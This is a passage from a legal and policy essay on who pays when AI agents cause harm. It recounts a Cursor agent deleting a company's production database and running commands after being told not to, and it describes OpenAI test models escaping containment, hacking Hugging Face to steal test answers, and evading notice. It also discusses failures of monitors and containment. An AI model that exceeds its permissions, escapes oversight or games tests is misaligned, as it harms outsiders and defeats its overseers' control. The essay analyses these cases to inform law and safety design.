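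Anthropic also limits its liability. The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who’s Actually Liable?* (2026) explains that AI companies typically offer their services "as is" and cap what a customer can claim, and that Anthropic's cap depends partly on the fees the customer has paid. PocketOS, however, used Claude through Cursor. If it had no contract with Anthropic, the cap would not apply to it, but it also could not sue Anthropic for breach of contract.

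Liability caps based on fees don't reflect how much damage an agent can do. If a company pays $200 a month for a coding agent and its contract limits claims to six months' fees, the company could recover at most $1,200, whether the agent deleted one day's bookings or three months' worth. American courts usually enforce such limits between businesses, although many make an exception for gross negligence.

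Where a customer must bring a claim can matter as much as the cap. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Cursor replaced private arbitration with lawsuits in two Texas counties on August 13, 2026. A small company in another state might spend more than $1,200 before its first hearing. The change could still help other customers, because courts publish rulings and arbitrators generally do not.

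Large customers may be able to negotiate. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, combines its standard terms with any purchase document both sides have signed (*Enterprise Terms of Service*, 2026). A bank buying thousands of licences could ask for a higher liability cap there, but a company the size of PocketOS would have little bargaining power.

Hosting companies are also changing their contracts. Vercel, which offers services similar to Railway's, has introduced terms on "shared responsibility" for actions that AI takes in a customer's account, whether the AI is Vercel's own or an outside tool the customer connects. A customer harmed by an outside agent could therefore be partly responsible under its contracts with both the agent's supplier and the hosting company.

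Customers may also be able to argue that a vendor's advertising misled them. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that "can stop" commands capable of destroying production environments. He had relied on claims like this one, although "can stop" is not a promise to stop every such command. Brinsa notes that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, supported a 2024 case against the company DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. A vendor that exaggerates its safety features could face a similar case, though the case would not necessarily compensate customers who believed the claims.

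### Why discipline does not work on software

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents would work on AI agents. A principal can reward a human agent's good work, watch the agent, and punish misconduct, but each method depends on human traits that software may lack.

Rewards such as bonuses and company shares work because people want money. Developers could perhaps build an AI agent that cared about its own resources, but it would then have a reason to favour itself over its user, which is the conflict that agency law is meant to control. Kolt adds that human agents often cause harm because they are disloyal, while AI agents often cause it because they are not competent enough for the task. The deletion at PocketOS looks like a failure of competence, since the agent gained nothing from it and a bonus would not have helped it identify the volume that held the live data.

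Monitoring AI agents is difficult because they act so quickly. Nobody could have read and stopped the request in nine seconds unless the system had been built to wait. People also use AI agents to save work, so watching every step removes much of the benefit. A second AI could keep up, but it might make the same mistakes. Kolt also points out that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. This is true of a monitor that only keeps records, but a guardrail can hold an action back until it passes a check.

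Punishment has even less effect, since penalties do not deter software. A customer can stop using an AI agent, but copies of the same model keep working for everyone else. Even after the deletion, Crane told Leib that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day.

Kolt's argument is convincing for the software but weaker for the companies behind it, which do care about money and reputation. Railway changed its API within days of Crane's post. Kolt therefore wants to hold companies liable, and suggests dividing responsibility based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Dividing it by how closely each company controlled the agent would be risky, because a company could then reduce its liability by supervising less.

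Railway could have prevented the loss most easily, because a delay on deletions would have protected all its customers, whichever agent they used. Anysphere controlled how its product asked for approval, Anthropic trained the model, and PocketOS could have kept a separate backup. Kolt's test makes Railway a strong candidate to pay, but it does not determine the size of each party's share.

### A duty to put the user first

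Some legal scholars want AI agents, and the companies that provide them, to meet a fiduciary's standard of loyalty. In some of the versions Kolt discusses, an agent might have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep its user's information confidential. A stricter rule would presume that the agent had been disloyal and require an explanation of how its actions had served the user. The legal duty would have to fall on a company, and developers would have to design the agent to act accordingly.

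Such a duty would suit the booking assistant whose deployer earns a commission from one airline. A traveller cannot bargain over a hidden commission or write an instruction against it. A duty to disclose the commission would solve that problem, and a duty of loyalty would cover conflicts that the traveller has not thought of.

It would have done little for PocketOS, because no company profited from the deletion. PocketOS needed a duty of *care* and a rule that a standard contract cannot cap liability for breaching that duty at a few months' fees. If a fiduciary law let providers cap their liability as they do now, customers would have a better claim but would recover little more money.

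Loyalty also becomes complicated when one company serves both sides. Kolt imagines a customer's AI agent negotiating a price with the seller's agent when the same company runs both. The company cannot get the buyer the lowest price and the seller the highest. It could run the two agents separately and tell both customers about the conflict, as some professional firms do when their clients have opposing interests. Kolt also warns that complete loyalty to users could harm everyone else.

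### Tokens, delays and separate backups

Several barriers would have protected PocketOS's data whatever the model did. The simplest is a token with fewer permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab disputes this and lists separate tokens for an account, a workspace and a single project. A customer can restrict a project token to one environment. The agent had found an account token, the broadest kind.

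With a token restricted to staging, the agent could not have deleted the production volume. This protection is structural as long as the agent cannot find a stronger token elsewhere. (The token at PocketOS was like the second card saved in the traveller's browser.) But Crane's token was for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the live system, he would have needed a production token, and restricting it to production would still have left the production volume exposed. He needed a token that could only change domains. The three kinds of token on Abdelwahab's list limit *where* the holder can act, but Crane complained mostly about *what* the holder can do there.

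A second barrier is to require an extra credential for deletion that the agent does not have. Crane proposes several kinds of confirmation, including a text message, an email or typing the volume's name. Typing the name would not stop an agent, which can do that itself. An email works only if the agent cannot read the inbox, and many personal assistants can. A physical security key or a prompt on a separate phone would be safer.

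Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, and the customer can undo them until then. This prevents permanent loss if somebody notices in time and the agent cannot shorten the delay. Crane noticed within minutes, but if an agent deleted a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the delay would end at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before many offices had reopened.

The delay also applies only to deleting volumes. In docrocket-mad's case, a command inside the database erased the data but left the volume in place. Abdelwahab's statement that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is therefore fair for the exact request the Cursor agent sent, but too broad for data loss in general. Abdelwahab also claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" through Railway's new connection for AI tools because the connection offers only a fixed set of actions. That is true only if none of those actions is dangerous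 and the agent cannot access Railway any other way.

Separate backups protect against the widest range of mistakes. If PocketOS had copied its database every night to another company's servers, and kept the password to those servers off the machine where the agent worked, it would have lost at most about a day of bookings. Service would still have been interrupted while engineers restored the data. PocketOS would also have needed to keep several older copies, because the next nightly run could otherwise have replaced the good copy with an empty database.

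### Instructions and the "approve" button

Most of the measures PocketOS relied on were probabilistic, meaning they made a harmful action less likely but could not rule it out. Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules both told the agent to be careful, and the model was one of the most capable on sale at the time. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". He cited an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

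Better training would help. Kolt discusses agents designed to be uncertain about what their principal wants, which makes them more likely to ask. Such an agent might have stopped at the failed login and asked Crane what to do. But it would still have to recognise that a situation was uncertain, and the Cursor agent apparently treated a guess as good enough.

Human approval stops an agent only if the software enforces it. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Even when the software works, a programmer may approve a request out of habit, like the traveller after many correct bookings. This is especially likely if the request shows a long volume number without identifying the volume as the one that holds the production database.

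Suppose a programmer approves one in ten harmful requests, and the agent makes ten such requests in a year. The chance of approving at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If narrow tokens and separate backups make nine of the ten harmless, the chance of a serious loss falls to 10%. The programmer would probably also read requests more carefully if the system asked for approval only before irreversible actions.

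## The Hugging Face break-in: harm to an outsider

Unlike PocketOS, which had agreed to terms with the companies it blamed, an outsider usually has no contract with anyone involved. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI models when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it never had a chance to demand safeguards or charge for the risk.

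### The break-in

OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that it had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could carry out cyberattacks. It had made both models less likely to refuse such work. To see everything they could do, it had also left out the filters that block high-risk hacking in its public products. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but the isolation failed. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them.

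*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), from the law firm Ballard Spahr, dates the escape to July 9 and the break-in to July 11. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that spread through several internal systems over a weekend, reading internal datasets and collecting credentials. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. On July 16 it still did not know whose model had attacked it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company later found the intruder had opened five customer datasets.

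Accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. But *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, also says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days later. Both versions could be true if OpenAI's staff saw something odd on their own network but did not know where it led. Either way, Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems before the two companies' teams had spoken.

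During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models also entered four accounts on four other online services. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Meta reported a similar case and blamed an outside testing firm's configuration mistake. According to Xinhua, California says OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but has publicly disclosed only 27.

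Hugging Face suffered the loss first, mostly in staff time, investigation and repairs. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for now, according to an AFP report in New Vision, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). OpenAI has given Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence. Unless OpenAI has also paid it privately, Hugging Face still bears the loss.

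### Two lawsuits by other people

On September 29, the nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. LASST alleges that OpenAI engaged in an unlawful practice by violating the state's computer crime law. It wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents.

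A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has to show an injury of its own. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public about the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's highest court accepted a somewhat similar injury from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI could answer that LASST briefs people about dangerous technology anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit".

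California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), obstructed his investigation. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). That reply may win some sympathy, but it also suggests that such escapes are foreseeable.

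The state is asking for court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. The penalties would come to $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or about $3.5 million if it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that California says took part in the July attack. Either sum is small for OpenAI, so the court orders matter more.

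Neither lawsuit is likely to compensate Hugging Face. LASST is not asking for damages, and the penalties would go to public funds. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly, but Hugging Face mainly lost the money it spent on cleanup, which OpenAI never received.

Both cases are at an early stage, and other AI companies are watching them. A day after LASST sued, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

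### Negligence without a contract

If Hugging Face or one of its customers sued for damages, the obvious claim would be negligence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by AFP, says that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Software cannot commit a wrong that OpenAI would be liable for, so the claimant has to show that the people who ran the test were careless.

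The lawsuits already contain much of what a claimant would need. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing outsiders' resources. LASST alleges in its complaint, which draws largely on technical reports by OpenAI and the research nonprofit METR, that agents had reached the internet by May 26, that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on July 5, and that it resumed the tests on July 7. If OpenAI did resume hacking tests two days after shutting down a compromised system, it will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

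OpenAI's better defence is that nobody could have foreseen the harm, since no AI model was known to have escaped a test and attacked an outsider. But courts generally require only that the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, and a break-in is a natural concern when a company tests how well software can break into systems. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, but that later defendants could not. Anthropic's three incidents go back to April, but Anthropic discovered them only after OpenAI's disclosure, so they are not evidence of what OpenAI should have known.

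Even a foreseeable risk does not make a company negligent if it took reasonable care. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. A defendant who skips the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that a two-week delay to check the isolation of a test costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%. If a break-in would cost outsiders $50 million, the delay prevents an average of 4% × $50 million, or $2 million, in harm, and a developer that skips it is careless. If a break-in would cost only $10 million, the delay prevents an average of $400,000 in harm, and the developer may reasonably skip it. Juries do not calculate like this, and nobody knows the true probabilities. But *B*, the burden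 of taking precautions, is real. After the attack, OpenAI imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and a claimant would say it should have accepted slower research before the attack.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That inference is weaker here because, while a carefully built car is expected to stop at red lights, it is much less clear that a carefully built test environment always contains the agent.

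Hugging Face's main difficulty might be that most of its costs look like pure economic loss. In 2019, California's highest court refused to let local businesses recover lost income in negligence after a huge gas leak, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that the machines it had to rebuild were damaged property. A customer whose dataset the agents only read would have a harder time. OpenAI could also ask the court to reduce any damages because Hugging Face's own systems had weaknesses, which Hugging Face closed after the attack.

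### Computer-crime law and the question of intent

Computer-crime law would suit Hugging Face better in this respect, because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart both let a computer's owner recover the cost of investigating an intrusion. But legislators wrote these laws for hackers, who mean to break in.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity* helps with one part of the claim, which is showing who "accessed" Hugging Face's computers. The judges treated the AI agent as a tool and the shopper who used it as the person who entered Amazon's computers. OpenAI set up the test and ran the models, and no customer gave them their task, so if anyone accessed Hugging Face's computers, it was OpenAI.

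But the CFAA also requires the access to be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its models to enter Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could fall under a provision on recklessness, meaning conscious disregard of a serious risk. That provision, though, covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage, so the access must still be intentional.

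Their two precedents do not require intent to cause damage, but both involve defendants who deliberately sent software to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge let a claim proceed against a carmaker over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged a car's system.

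California's law may be easier to use, because it also covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" *causes* a computer to be accessed. OpenAI caused the access in an everyday sense by running the test, so the dispute is about whether it did so knowingly. LASST alleges that employees or officers acted with actual knowledge or "willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding proof of something one strongly suspects. The warning signs between May and July make this arguable, though someone could have known that agents had got out without knowing that they would enter Hugging Face.

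A criminal case is even less likely. Calo doubts that one would succeed, because a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness. He says the company would have to be substantially certain that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. In June, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an executive order cannot remove a statute's intent requirement.

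### What AB 316 changes

LASST also relies on AB 316, the California law that stops companies from defending themselves by saying that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". A defendant in a negligence case can sometimes escape liability by showing that someone else's independent decision came between its carelessness and the harm. Without AB 316, OpenAI might argue that its test was imperfect but that the models themselves decided to attack Hugging Face. The law rules out that defense, but OpenAI could still dispute causation or blame others, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes, and it could argue that it took reasonable care.

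AB 316 helps LASST less with the computer crime claim, because the plaintiff has to prove knowledge and removing a defence does not supply that proof. OpenAI would say that it did not know the models were entering Hugging Face, which is different from blaming the models. The two arguments are close, though, because OpenAI's staff were unaware of the entry as a result of the models acting by themselves. A court could read AB 316 broadly enough to prevent OpenAI from relying on that ignorance. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the broader one would turn a law that removes a defence into one that creates liability without fault or knowledge.

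The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and proposes that a company that deploys an AI model be liable as if it had taken the model's actions itself. Where the law requires intent, courts would examine the model's intent. Under this rule, OpenAI would count as having hacked Hugging Face. As evidence of intent, a court could use METR's finding, cited in LASST's complaint, that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". But Kolt questions whether such text reflects how a model operates.

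### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Strict liability would avoid these questions about care and knowledge. American courts already impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. If debris hits a neighbour's roof, the blasting crew has to pay for the damage, however carefully it set the charges.

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants courts to treat advanced AI the same way. He argues that models are becoming better at hacking and that their guardrails are bound to be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever the developer does. He considers the OpenAI case a perfect example. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from having to interpret current research to decide what a careful developer would have done.

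Under the usual American test, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Porcaro admits that the first requirement is a problem, because courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage rather than stolen data. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially if a cyberattack causes physical harm. It would be much easier to apply to an AI agent that disabled a hospital's power supply than to one that copied test answers.

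The second part weakens Porcaro's proposal more than he acknowledges. More than a billion people use AI, so a court could hardly call it uncommon. But only a few organisations test powerful models for hacking skills with safeguards removed, and this resembles blasting much more than using a chatbot does. Porcaro's proposal might make the company that hosts a model and the user jointly liable, so a victim could collect the whole loss from either. That would be harsh on an ordinary user whose assistant did something they could not have predicted.

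Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Legislators could impose it instead. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The July attack fits that description closely, and Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter its systems. However, the final law would not help Hugging Face much unless it also covered the cost of investigating an attack. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The European Union has already adopted no-fault liability for defective software, though it limits the kinds of loss covered.

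### Placing the loss on the cheapest avoider

The economic argument for making developers pay for harm to strangers is that it gives them a reason to spend money on safety until further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent. Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that when OpenAI sells a product, the price reflects what the buyer and seller gain and lose but not the risk to anyone else, which economists call an *externality*.

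In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi turned this into a rule that the law should place a loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose a thousand companies could each protect themselves against escaped AI agents for $20,000, or $20 million in total. If the developer could provide the same protection through a delay that cost it $1 million, the developer should bear the loss. Companies that already deal with each other can sometimes reach this result by contract, as PocketOS and Railway might have done, but OpenAI could not bargain with every company its models might attack.

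In the July break-in, OpenAI, the developer, looks like the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. It chose when to run the test, which safeguards to remove and how closely to watch. Hugging Face did not know that the test existed. California argues in its complaint that people who use the internet should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

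Hugging Face still had some control, because it could have fixed the weaknesses in its systems earlier. That would have been worthwhile anyway, since the same fixes keep out criminals. If developers had to compensate every victim in full, some companies might neglect their security. Reducing the compensation owed to careless victims would address this reasonably well, and a strict liability rule can include such a reduction.

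Negligence would also encourage OpenAI to be careful, so the case for strict liability depends on what it adds. In the earlier example, a $1 million delay cut the risk of a $50 million break-in from 5% to 1%. Under negligence, a developer that paid for the delay has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if the break-in happens, but outsiders still face an average loss of 1% × $50 million, or $500,000, from each test. If the test earns the developer $300,000 after its own costs, the developer will run it, even though the developer and outsiders together lose $200,000 on average. Under strict liability, it would cancel the test or find a safer one. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate for this kind of remaining risk.

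Strict liability may also change how companies spend their safety budgets. Ballard Spahr advises companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against claims of recklessness. The advice is sensible, but the record protects outsiders only if writing it changes the decision. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that fault-based rules encourage such paperwork, while a company that must pay regardless of fault has reason to invest in preventing harm.

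### Objections to strict liability

Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports growing interest in strict liability but cautions that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

Liability could fail in several ways. A victim has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face at first did not know whose model had attacked it. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. If an agent has no identifiable owner, there may be nobody to sue. And if a developer expects that a catastrophe would bankrupt it before it could pay the damages, a $100 billion bill deters it no more than a smaller one that would also ruin it.

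Each of these problems has a partial remedy. A duty to report incidents would help victims find out who harmed them, and in October the White House ordered frontier AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and help those affected. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to compensate victims. Weil also proposes letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that a developer pays for the risk of a catastrophe while it can still afford to. These remedies would leave gaps, but negligence has the same weaknesses and also requires proof of fault.

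The objection about open-source AI is more serious. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot monitor it, switch it off or charge for each use. If the developer were strictly liable for everything strangers did with the model, it would probably stop publishing, and defenders could lose a tool they need. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's commands after the July attack, the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, a model with downloadable weights, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A supporter of strict liability could reply that a free model may still harm outsiders, who should not have to subsidise it. A fairer compromise would be to make the company that runs the model liable for how that company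 uses it.

Liability might lead AI companies to enter their customers' markets, because it gives them more reason to control how their models are used. A developer that had to pay for every error in a travel app built on its model might prefer to run its own travel app, where it could set the safeguards and keep the profits. The app companies would lose business, and travellers would have fewer apps to choose from. The developer could instead charge risky customers more or require them to cover certain losses, as suppliers in other industries do. Lior thinks AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy a model should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

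The last two objections mostly concern models that other people use. They have little force against strict liability for a developer's own tests, which involve no public release or customer. A strict liability rule limited to such tests would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

Older objections apply to AI liability in general. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who fears that differing state rules would stifle innovation and burden small developers. Frazier also considers it premature to rely on tort law while norms for AI are so new. This second objection is a good argument against negligence liability, which needs a standard of reasonable care, but a weaker one against strict liability, which needs no such standard.

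### Containment and halting

After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype. This is a structural protection against that model as long as nobody reactivates it or runs another copy, but the company has continued to build others. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes broader changes, including tighter limits on network access, confinement of the programs that models run, automated security tests, closer monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. In November, the company added in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

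Cutting the internet connection is a structural protection because a model with no route to Hugging Face cannot attack it, however capable or persistent the model is. This works only if every route is closed, which OpenAI had also assumed about the test environment in July. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the containment, which is a good way to find mistakes but cannot prove that none remain.

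Better alignment training and monitoring make harm less likely but cannot rule it out. METR has told Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain those models.

The halt system and the incident process limit the damage once containment has failed. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. One House member from each party introduced it on July 23, citing the attack. Such a switch can act quickly enough. Hugging Face recorded 17,000 events over about two and a half days, or one every 13 seconds on average. At that pace, about three more events would occur in the 35 seconds after a halt order.

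But someone has to give the order, and Reuters reports that OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that the attack was its own. Six more days at the same pace would have added about 40,000 events. Hugging Face prevented that by detecting the intruder itself. It has since changed its alerts so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes, even at weekends.

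## The EU Product Liability Directive and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: naming the payer in advance

After the break-in at Hugging Face, lawyers had to look through older laws on negligence, public nuisance and hacking for one that might make OpenAI pay. Legislators can spare victims some of that search by deciding in advance who is responsible for what a machine does. The EU's Product Liability Directive does this for defective software by giving injured people a claim against the manufacturer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does it for self-driving cars by making a company responsible for the driving, and it also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution.

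### Software as a product

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but the old law left doubt about whether software was a product. Under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853 (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), software is now a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system is a manufacturer.

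The directive does not count information as a product, so it could apply differently to chatbots and agents. It excludes the contents of e-books and media files, and a court might treat a chatbot's false answer about bereavement fares the same way. An agent that deletes a folder, however, causes damage by running, which is how the directive describes software causing damage.

A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name or trademark on a product that someone else made. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand. A travel company that puts its logo on a booking assistant would therefore be the assistant's manufacturer, even if a supplier built all of it. The developer of the underlying model is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. When both companies are liable, the injured person can claim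 the full amount from either one, and the companies must divide it between themselves.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can claim against a "fulfilment service provider", which the directive defines as a business that does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. This chain works better for physical goods than for software, because a European who downloads an agent directly from a Californian company may have nobody in the EU to sue. An app store that counts as a distributor is liable only if it is asked to name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier and fails to do so within a month.

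Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds a commercial assistant on an exempt open-source model is liable for the model's defects, but the model's makers are not. This partly answers the worry that strict liability would stop developers from publishing models, but a developer loses the exemption if it charges for the software or takes users' personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only for certain limited purposes.

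The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the starting date by one day, so the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but it may be hard to say which products are older when software changes every few weeks. Under the directive, a substantial modification creates a new product on the day it happens, even if it comes through an update or an AI system's continued learning. Where product safety law has no test for this, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates, changes or increases a hazard. If an assistant could only search for fares in 2025, an update in 2027 that lets it pay for them would probably make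 it a new product, while a bug fix would not.

### What the injured person has to prove

Only human beings, not companies, have a right to compensation. They must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect. They consider the product's foreseeable use, including by people who are not concentrating, its cybersecurity, and any ability to learn after its release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Aesthetify's argument that no human had chosen its chatbot's answers would therefore fail here too. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe,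 so a notice that the agent may make mistakes would not be enough.

The directive does not say how many mistakes the public has to accept. Suppose an agent that tidies files deletes the wrong folder once in 100,000 runs. A court could find the agent defective because people are entitled to expect software never to do this, or not defective because people know such tools occasionally fail. If the court decided by asking whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done better, it would be applying something close to a negligence test.

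Several rules help with proof. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, and the court can order the company to present it in a form that is easy to understand. For an AI agent, the most useful evidence would probably be the record of the instructions it received and the commands it sent. The directive also requires courts to make certain presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut:

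| If it is clear that | the court presumes |
|---|---|
| the defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | a defect |
| the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | a defect |
| an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | a defect |
| the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | the causal link |
| proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | the defect, the causal link or both |

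The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An agent told to remove duplicate photographs that removes every photograph seems comparable. If it removes forty blurred pictures that the user might well have wanted gone, the malfunction is less obvious, and the claimant would probably have to rely on the last row. To use it, the claimant would not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

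### Defences and contract terms

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, that the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, or that the defect probably arose after the product's release. The third defence is nearly useless to companies that sell AI agents, because it does not apply to defects caused by software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps that control for as long as it can send updates.

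The defence most likely to cause argument is *development risk*, under which a manufacturer is not liable if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. Developers may point out that nobody can fully predict what a large model will do. For prompt injection, however, the defence looks weak, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have fixed it. A developer that knows its agent sometimes follows planted instructions has already discovered the problem. It might do better to argue that the agent was never defective, because the public cannot expect perfect resistance to such attacks.

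Under the directive, if an agent was defective, an attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. This favours victims more than the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that developers are usually not liable when a bad actor misuses their systems. The victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation, for instance if they carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A manufacturer would surely argue that keeping no backup also counts as fault.

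No contract can limit or exclude these rights, and member states may not cap compensation. A clause limiting claims to a few months' fees, like those in American AI companies' terms, would not affect a European consumer's claim under the directive. But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage.

### The ticket, the photographs and the database

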